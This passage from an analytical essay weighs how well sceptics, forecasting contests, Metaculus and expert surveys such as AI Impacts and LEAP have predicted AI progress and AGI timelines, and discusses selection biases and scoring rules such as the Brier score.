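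No human checked the verdicts. Anthropic's model Claude produced the main scores using its own judgment, without recording its reasons or sources. Goldblatt also ran a more conservative check with ChatGPT, which sorted the claims into 164 themes and compared them with documents from AI companies. The two models' verdicts matched on security and bubbles but differed on borderline cases. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

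One reader asked why the claim that Tesla's names for its driver-assistance software could cause deaths was marked as supported. Goldblatt replied that there was real evidence for it, including government investigations of crashes, but that his data contained none of it: "Right now it's just 'Claude said so.'" He described the dataset as closer to "a structured first draft than a final verdict". That seems about right, because the dataset is probably informative about the broad pattern but not about any single claim.

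Many of the claims were also very safe, a problem that better checking would not fix. Another reader went through the data and found that the supported claims included "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand", a complaint about a generated picture. Marcus was right, but he was not predicting anything, and an enthusiast who expected AGI by 2030 would have agreed with him.

### An audit of Zitron

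Ed Zitron, who writes a popular newsletter attacking the AI industry, came out much worse. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu calls him the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen. Luu had seen a screenshot of a Reddit post mocking Zitron's forecasts, but could not tell whether the poster had picked the worst ones. So he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying failures or successes, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to.

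Luu scored only predictions that had come due, and removed any that were unfalsifiable or almost certain to come true. For instance, Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. The Reddit poster counted this as a failure because OpenAI did not collapse. Luu pointed out that Zitron had not been wrong, since OpenAI had raised the money, but left the prediction out because a company that spends more than it earns has few other options.

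Several of the remaining predictions failed by a wide margin:

- In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that big technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, no longer really knew how to grow. In 2025 revenue rose by 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft.
- He thought a forecast of 500 million users for Google's Gemini was so unrealistic that the head of Google deserved to lose his job over it. Gemini reached 750 million.
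- He claimed that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no realistic buyer. It sold for $60 billion.
- In 2024 he argued that hallucinations were as rare as they would ever be, which would have capped AI's performance at that year's level.

Luu found Zitron's reasoning as bad as his results. Zitron argued that Meta was in decline by citing an outside company's estimate that Facebook was losing users, although Meta's own figures showed growing use of its products. On hallucinations, Luu had noted in 2024 that a programmer could already get much better code from a model by running it in a loop until the code passed its tests.

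Luu is openly contemptuous of Zitron, scored the predictions alone, and expected his review to contain errors. After publication he corrected an item that he had read as being about GPT-5 but that was probably about GPT-4.5. He also treats Zitron's angriest sentences as if they stated a probability of 99.9999%, which is unfair to a writer who exaggerates for effect. But Meta's revenue can be checked independently of Luu's opinion of Zitron, and Zitron's largest misses would still count as misses on a much more sympathetic reading.

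The choice of Zitron matters more. For an earlier review of futurists, Luu (2022) took the names from a Wikipedia list to avoid choosing the predictors himself. But he came to Zitron through a post about how wrong Zitron had been, so a bad result was likely from the start. It tells us little about less prominent or more careful sceptics.

Most of the clearest misses are also about business. Meta earns its money mainly from advertising, so its growth is little evidence that AGI is near. Luu says that the collapse of particular AI companies would mainly change who gets rich. The forecasts that matter for timelines are about what the technology can do. simianwords, a critic who collects Zitron's predictions on Hacker News, quotes one from 2024 in which Zitron saw "no signs" that the current type of language model could do significantly more than it already did. Soon afterwards, companies released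 models that work through a problem at length before answering.

Zitron's predictions have since become harder to audit. Luu quotes him as deciding that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time" and notes that he made relatively fewer dated predictions after that.

### Which claims should count?

Goldblatt and Luu did not count the same things, so their audits don't establish that Marcus is a good forecaster and Zitron a bad one, though that may be true. Goldblatt included descriptions of AI as it was when Marcus wrote, which gave Marcus many easy successes. Luu left such statements out even when they were false, such as Zitron's claim in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Zitron's record would look even worse under Goldblatt's rule, and Marcus's would probably look less good under Luu's.

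Descriptions of current models are still useful. A hospital deciding whether to let a chatbot advise patients needs to know its present defects, and Marcus may be a better guide to those than someone with an accurate timeline. A description can also become evidence about the future if it stays true for long enough, as Marcus's complaint about hallucinations has through several generations of models. But "today's models invent facts" is not a forecast of when they will stop, and people who disagree by decades about AGI can all accept it.

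For the same reason, many safe claims cannot make up for a few important errors. Imagine a critic who makes 100 claims, each with 99.9% confidence, and is right 90% of the time. The 90 correct claims are that current models have some defect, and the 10 wrong ones are that progress is about to stop.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, does not fix this. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for a claim that came true and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. Each of the critic's wrong claims scores almost 1 and each right one almost 0, for an average of about 0.10. Somebody who answered "50%" to every question would score 0.25. The critic therefore looks quite skilled, despite having been confidently wrong every time about the only question that matters for a timeline. Luu similarly objects to crediting Zitron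 with predictions that were almost certain to come true.

To get around this problem, a reader in the Hacker News thread suggested linking claims into chains and giving a true claim less credit when its author uses it to support a false conclusion. This seems right in principle. If Marcus cites real defects to argue that the technology has stalled, being right about the defects should not make up for a false conclusion. Goldblatt did not score chains, but he reported that Marcus's claims about deep learning "hitting a wall" grew more frequent even as evidence against them accumulated. Deep learning is the method behind language models, so these claims bear on timelines much more directly than claims about cats or security.

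Somebody would still have to decide which conclusion was central, and the two sides disagree about that. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a writer who appears to be Marcus says he mainly argued in 2022 that simply adding more training data would not cure hallucinations or fix reasoning, and that this still seems to be true. It may well be, since much of the later improvement in reasoning came from training models by trial and reward rather than on more text, and models still hallucinate. But a reader who took "hitting a wall" to mean that AI would stop improving, and set a timeline accordingly, would have been badly misled.

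## Forecasting contests scored against results

Forecasting contests avoid most of the cherry-picking that weakens collections of quoted predictions that failed. The organisers set the questions before anybody knows the answers, every entrant gives a probability or a range for each question, and the organisers score every answer. Nobody can drop a bad forecast or single out an opponent's worst remark. Some selection remains, because the organisers decide what to ask and forecasters decide whether to enter.

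Contests also show how wrong a forecast was. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 40% chance made little or no mistake, while one who gave it 2% was either badly wrong or unlucky. It takes several such questions to tell which.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 entrants predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of mathematics competition problems, and MMLU is the broad examination Massive Multitask Language Understanding. The other two tested the recognition of videos and images. For June 2022, the forecasts and results were:

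| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The best MATH score was 6.9% when they made their forecasts, and they did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had found even that prediction startlingly bold. In the abstract of his talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) said that progress had been much faster than predicted.

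The size of the error in the MATH forecast depended partly on luck. The forecast was 12.7%, and a model that scored 50.3% came out on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the model had come out a day later, the forecast would have been too high. The forecast for June 2023 would still have been too low, at 21% against a best score of 69.6%.

The contest's design may also have contributed to the entrants' errors. Prizes came to about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range entrants could enter. Steinhardt could partly test both explanations because he had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, and its members could enter any range they liked. The score achieved in 2022 was already higher than three-quarters of the outcomes they considered likely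 for 2026.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. He later ranked himself and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, roughly level at the top. He put AI experts from a separate tournament next, then that tournament's superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on earlier questions, and the Hypermind entrants last. The Hypermind entrants did well on MATH this time, but their July 2022 median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Steinhardt had warned publicly that 72.5% was too low, since combining two existing methods ought to give about 74%.

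This ranking is rough. Steinhardt was judging himself, on two questions. The other tournament had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he had to compare its forecasts with newer Metaculus forecasts instead of results.

After the first year, Steinhardt thought that AI researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. He based this partly on conversations, including one with somebody who called the MATH benchmark pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He changed his mind when experts gave formal forecasts, with a little money at stake, and looked better than the generalists. He suggested that they had made more effort, and that experts who register forecasts may be unusually good at forecasting. Many of the famous failed claims about language models are more like the remark about MATH than a formal forecast, so they may exaggerate how badly the same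 people would do if asked for probabilities.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, with deadlines from a couple of years away to the end of the century, and tried to persuade each other to change their forecasts.

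By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
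| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters were clearly too pessimistic about AI progress, giving three of the four outcomes less than a 10% chance. The experts' probabilities also tended to be too low, but those for MMLU and QuALITY were not serious mistakes. Nobody chose these questions because sceptics had got them wrong, so the table is better evidence of a shared error than a list of quotations from sceptics.

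The results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are only partly independent evidence, though, because the same language models raised all three scores. The two wagers that GPT-4 upset overlap in the same way. The Olympiad result adds more independent evidence because it came later and required long proofs rather than short answers.

The superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH partly because they had not followed the news. In the first stage of the tournament they gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although a model had just reached 50.3%. They later raised their forecasts. Steinhardt thought the experts might have started higher simply because they had heard about the new model in time. If so, the experts' advantage came partly from being better informed, which is easier to achieve than better forecasting judgment.

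On green technology, by contrast, both superforecasters and experts expected more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

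The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI and climate experts were different people, but the pattern is a reason to be cautious about attributing the AI experts' better results to a better understanding of AI. People who work on a technology may tend to be optimistic about it, and optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate for AI.

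Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the third percentile of participants. The superforecasters were therefore skilled forecasters in general, but they still underestimated AI. This is stronger evidence of a systematic error than underestimates from people who forecast everything badly.

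Individual forecasters, on average, failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The questions favoured these rules, because many of them concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not show an advantage over continuing the trend. Good near-term forecasting may therefore consist largely of following the trend unless there is a strong reason to depart from it.

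The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This counts against the argument from failed predictions, which assumes that short-run errors are evidence about long-run views. It does not directly refute that argument, because the accuracy scores cover hydrogen and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and somebody can expect powerful AI soon without thinking it dangerous.

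### Metaculus and questions beyond benchmarks

Metaculus has published forecasts on AI for longer than either contest, and its questions cover spending, research papers and computer hardware as well as test scores. Its early record does not suggest that forecasters always underestimate AI progress.

*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) covers 41 questions about whether a development would occur by a given date. The forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, the chance of a count that low would have been about 2.5%. But AI developments tend to arrive together, so the questions were not independent and the result is less surprising than that figure suggests. Half of the 41 questions ran for 77 days or less. On 16 questions that asked for a number, progress was faster than expected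 eight times and slower eight times. Only two of the 16 answers fell inside the middle half of the forecast range, where about eight should have been, so the forecasters were overconfident in both directions.

Dillon also looked at another 41 questions, which asked when some event would happen. Seven had been settled, and six of those seven events had come earlier than forecast. This doesn't show that progress was surprisingly fast, because questions about events that come early are settled first. If people expect an event in 2035 and somebody checks in 2021, the question will still be open unless the event came early. The same bias can affect forecasts well beyond Metaculus.

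To get round this, he counted every question that the forecasters had given at least a 25% chance of being settled by then. The forecasts implied that at least five or six of these 11 questions should have been settled, but only four were. The count may be off, because the person who had written many of the questions said that up to 40 were overdue for a decision and then never settled them. Still, on this fairer count the forecasters had, if anything, expected too much progress, although six early events out of seven had seemed to strongly support people who expect fast progress. Lists of things that AI has done "ahead of schedule" have the same flaw unless they also include the things that are late.

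*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress in the forecasts for a later Metaculus tournament, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear answers. The forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts, such as those for the stock-market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but chance could explain that.

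This would fit with AI improving quickly on tests while its wider effects lag. Prieto raised the possibility but distrusted some of the evidence for it. The questions about computing power concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of new papers over six months depend on when conferences set their deadlines. Most of the questions also fell due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon afterwards, so they provide little evidence about the economy since then.

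About 70% of these forecasts were more accurate than one that spreads its probability evenly over every possible answer. On the scale Prieto used, where that even spread scores zero and higher is better, the tournament averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. AI seems to be harder to forecast than most subjects, though the tournament may also have attracted less effort.

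*Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (Metaculus, 2023) disputed a claim that the site's AI forecasts were close to chance. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the crowd's Brier score was 0.207, and a version that gives more weight to forecasters with good records scored 0.182. Both beat the 0.25 that comes from always answering "50%". On 88 numerical questions, the crowd's average error on a comparable scale was 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly. The paper also noted that if every stated probability on the yes-or-no questions had been exactly right, the score would have been worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time by luck.

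The forecasts were better than guessing, so the defence is fair but limited. The analysts worked for the site and had not published their code when a reader asked for it. Their questions also covered export bans, company funding and new laws, and they acknowledged that a good record across such a mixture does not guarantee an accurate forecast about AGI.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

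All of these contests drew at least partly on generalists. AI Digest, a site that explains trends in AI, ran a survey for 2025 whose 421 entrants came mostly from its newsletter and its posts on X. As a group, they were nearly the opposite of sceptics. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad result such as human extinction.

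| Question for the end of 2025 | Known when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; a human baseline scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
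| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and much better than those in Steinhardt's first year. Some of the accuracy on FrontierMath came from errors that cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that worked through problems at length, and reported a score of about 25%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median from afterwards was about 10% above it.

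The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high because the benchmark was faulty. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so 81% was perhaps close to the highest score an honest solver could get.

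Revenue was the largest surprise. Even people who expected machines to overtake workers within five years underestimated how fast AI companies' sales would grow. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI calculated that tripling a more accurate figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the $30.4 billion that the companies reached. Among entrants who gave a range they were 80% sure of, only 58% gave one that contained the right answer.

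The forecasters overestimated public alarm, and their predictions of the dangers OpenAI would report were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. They gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for its models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Events with a 30% chance happen often, so the weapons forecast is not much of a mistake by itself.

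The AI Futures Project wrote in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the entrants' success on the benchmark questions would "naively indicate" that human-level AI is roughly on track for 2030, the date the median entrant gave. The inference is naive because entrants who expected such AI after 2030 scored slightly better on those questions, by a margin that could easily be chance. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, if some of them think that benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades, disagrees with shorter-timeline forecasters largely on this point.

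The survey also can't show whether believers forecast AI better than superforecasters do, because the tournament's superforecasters had a harder task. They were forecasting two or three years ahead in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, while the survey's entrants were forecasting one year ahead, when language models were already in wide use.

AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026, and entries closed in January. It can't be scored until the year ends, but there are some early signs. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the length of the longest task, on METR's measure, that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April.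 On 8 May, METR reported a new record of 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting who came third in the 2025 survey, has also scored her own predictions for 2026. In January she listed five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She reports in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that AI had clearly done two of these tasks by mid-August. It had completed a Pokémon game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old and solved the hardest problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad. Two others, making a simple visual novel and writing a publishable mathematics paper, were arguable. No AI had organised a wedding, and she was unsure whether one could manage a child's birthday party.

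Cotra's impression is that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. The tally alone does not show that, because her probabilities imply about five successes by the end of the year, and two to four by August is roughly on schedule. The speed in mathematics is more striking, since she had given the paper only a 20% chance. But she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which she says also makes them easier for AI, and she relied heavily on two AI models for the scoring.

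### Questions that resolve in 2030

Many of the AI questions scored in these contests concern benchmarks. Others concern company revenue, hardware, research papers or new laws, but the contests have not scored any forecast of transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues likewise say that AGI forecasting "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". The contests therefore give good evidence that many careful people underestimated benchmark progress in the early 2020s, but they do not show whether the same people are wrong about when AI will transform the economy.

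The tournament's next set of answers, due in 2030, comes somewhat closer. The participants forecast:

- whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists
- when the first publicly known advanced AI will appear
- how much the United States will spend on computer research and development
- what share of people in the mostly rich countries of the OECD will be in the labour force
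- what percentage of American output will come from software and information services.

Superforecasters gave the question about Bostrom a 1% chance of resolving yes, and domain experts gave it 9%. A yes would be strong evidence against the superforecasters, though it would rest on one man's judgment of a disputed term. Since both groups thought a no was very likely, that result would be weak evidence of which group forecast better.

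The questions about the labour force and American output concern economic effects rather than test scores, so the results could show whether forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores also underestimated AI's effects on the economy. However, a forecaster who expects transformative AI in 2040 could predict ordinary economic figures for 2030 and be right about both.

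## Expert surveys on when advanced AI will arrive

In surveys, experts estimate when machines will surpass people at everything. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but there are indirect ways to judge them, such as seeing how they change from year to year and with the wording of the question, and checking the same experts' forecasts for particular tasks.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest and longest-running survey series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016, it has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It published the latest results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

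The surveys concern "high-level machine intelligence". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, defines this as the point when machines can do every task without help, better and more cheaply than people. Respondents ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in serving on a jury, and consider what would be feasible rather than what firms would adopt. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called this a very high bar because it covers every task, including physical ones.

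Each respondent pairs several probabilities with dates. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, combine the curves, and report the year when the combined probability reaches 50%. Some respondents answer a separate question about when every occupation could be fully automated.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task: 50% chance by | Every occupation: 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
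| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two figures for 2022 come from different analyses. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gave 2059 as a preliminary result, and the paper on the next survey gave 2060.

Surveyed researchers expected high-level machine intelligence to be 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Eight years of that drop are time that had passed, and the other 19 are because the forecast date moved earlier. Most of that 19-year shift came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had already overturned some sceptical claims before 2022, but the forecast date had hardly moved.

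AI Impacts collected the answers behind the 2024 figures in December 2024, so the figures are older than their publication date suggests. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and about 10% of the recipients replied. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it used to find participants. Those researchers may know more about coming models, but they also have a stake in them.

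A low response rate would matter most if people who expect advanced AI early were more willing to respond. In 2023 the analysts found that most of the groups they could compare had responded at similar rates, which is mildly reassuring. AI Impacts noted that the 2023 survey also drew on six venues, up from two the year before. The wider sample could explain some of the 13-year shift, though the new models seem more likely to have caused most of it.

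Respondents also disagree widely, and their views had not converged in 2023. The uncertainty range around the combined forecast narrowed that year only because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average.

### Why automating every job comes out decades later

Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job too. The date forecast in response to the occupations question should therefore be no later than the one for tasks. Instead, it was 56 years later in the 2024 survey, 69 years later in 2023 and more than a century later in 2022.

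Sarma and colleagues say the date is later because full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. That doesn't fit the question, which asks when occupations will become fully *automatable*. Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, but thinks differences in definition and presentation may contribute.

One plausible cause is the order of the questions. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents to the occupations question first considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about surgeons may give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. AI Impacts randomly assigns the two questions to different people, so individual respondents need not have contradicted themselves.

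Smaller changes in how a question is presented also affect the answers. Surveys ask some respondents for the year by which the technology will have a 50% chance of existing, and others for the chance that it will exist by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Estimates shifted by as much between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but framing doesn't explain that change because the two surveys asked nearly identical questions.

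AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the tasks and occupations questions and reporting a range instead of a single median. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is much less striking than the 2047 date from the tasks question, but probably fairer. Quoting only the tasks date leaves out the answers about occupations, which favour sceptics about pace.

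### Forecasts for single tasks

The surveys also cover narrower achievements, some of which have now happened or passed their predicted dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, covers 32 such milestones as well as several occupations. The 2023 survey included 39 tasks, according to TIME.

| Task or job | Survey | 50% chance by | Position in October 2026 |
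|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2016 | about 2022 | Late |
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | On time or a little early |
| Write a high-school essay that earns high marks | 2016 | 2026 | About three years early |
| Work as a retail salesperson | 2016 | 2031 | Not done, not yet due |
| Work as a surgeon | 2016 | 2053 | Not done, not yet due |
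| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | Arguable, but far ahead of schedule |

Some of these grades need judgment. The essay also had to get past plagiarism detectors, and "publishable in top journals" is a higher standard than the publishable paper that Ajeya Cotra considered arguably within AI's reach by August 2026. Still, models have exhausted the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so the 22-year mathematics forecast reported by VentureBeat now looks much too long.

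The early arrivals alone don't show that the researchers were always too cautious, because tasks that arrive early are settled first, as with the Metaculus questions that Dillon examined. Of the three tasks in the table that have come due, one was late, one was roughly on time and one was early. Three tasks are too few to give a rate, but the direction of the errors is suggestive. Machines learned to write well sooner than the researchers expected but have taken longer to handle cloth, and high-level machine intelligence requires both abilities.

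In 2016, surveyed AI researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to write a bestselling book by 2049. By 2023 they expected this before 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. That is a shift of about two decades, compared with 14 years for their forecast of when machines will be able to do every task.

The 2023 forecasts are also somewhat at odds with each other. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, but they expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047. These forecasts are not strictly inconsistent, because a machine could surpass people at everything people can do and still fail at a problem no person has solved. But the closeness of the dates suggests that respondents did not work out the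 2047 date from their forecasts for individual tasks.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the 2022 tournament, now runs a three-year survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them about AGI, here meaning AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

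The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

That assumption gives earlier dates than an ordinary median would. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the overall chance is about 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% some years later. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from two questions that different people may have answered differently.

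LEAP's experts gave a later date than the AI Impacts respondents had given 16 months earlier, even though LEAP's definition excludes jobs that are mainly physical. The demanding definition therefore does not fully explain the late dates. LEAP asked about occupations, which seem to get later dates than tasks do, and its panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as people who build AI systems.

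Some LEAP questions ask panellists to predict what the panel will later judge to have happened, rather than what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report because it had misdescribed one such question.

There is some evidence that the panel is too cautious about the near future. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute commented that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, citing LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The panel's year-end forecast for METR's time horizon also appears too low, since a model had nearly reached it by early May.

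This is a good reason to expect the panel's next benchmark forecasts to be too low, but a weaker reason to move the 2050 date, because an expert may have underestimated programming scores and still be right that some other professions will take decades. Superforecasters forecast AI benchmark results poorly in the 2022 tournament, yet in this survey they gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than the experts did.

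### Why Metaculus dates moved later

Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI much sooner than either group of survey experts, but their median dates for two well-known AGI questions moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, despite large gains on benchmarks. On 26 July 2026, the median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900).

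Part of the delay may come from the rules for settling the questions. To count as weakly general, a single system must, among other things, pass a particular kind of Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice. AI companies have little reason to run these tests on their newest models, so the question could stay open after a capable system exists. The other question requires a system that can assemble a complicated model car, and faster progress in mathematics does little to bring that date forward.

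A median can also move later simply because time has passed and the question is still open. Suppose forecasters give a 20% chance that a question will be settled within a year, and the year passes without a result. They should spread that 20% over the remaining dates in proportion to the probabilities they had already given those dates. The new median is the date by which they had originally given a 60% chance, which is later than the old median. Some forecasters may also have become more doubtful about AGI, and the medians alone do not show how much each cause contributed.

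### A poll from October 2026

A newer poll produced much earlier dates, but it is weak evidence. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22% said that AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll's definition of AGI was looser than LEAP's, requiring only that a system match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

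Just over half of the respondents also thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Since about 66% thought AGI already existed or was at most five years away, at least 18% must have held both views. So LeCun is not unusual in doubting current methods but not placing AGI many decades away.

### What a shift towards earlier dates shows

Researchers who expected high-level machine intelligence around 2060 switched to 2047 after a single year, so something must have surprised them. This supports the claim that many experts, including some who were not public sceptics, underestimated language models. It does not show that either 2047 or 2042 is correct, because people who have just been surprised can change their minds too little or too much.

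Earlier surveys give some reason for caution. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median date between 2040 and 2050 from a survey conducted years before language models became impressive. The survey questioned a different group and used a definition that was easier to meet, a machine that could do most human professions about as well as a typical person. But its median is similar to the latest AI Impacts date, which shows that experts can give such dates without having seen modern AI.

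Expert forecasts have also moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 follow-up with people who had answered the 2016 survey. Their combined date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many individual milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had. Experts who find that particular tasks are easier than expected evidently do not necessarily forecast general ability sooner.

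Sarma and colleagues argue that the recent shift is more convincing because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Agreement between these methods would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. But survey respondents and prediction-market forecasters saw the same releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and read one another's forecasts, so if one group overreacted, the other probably did too.

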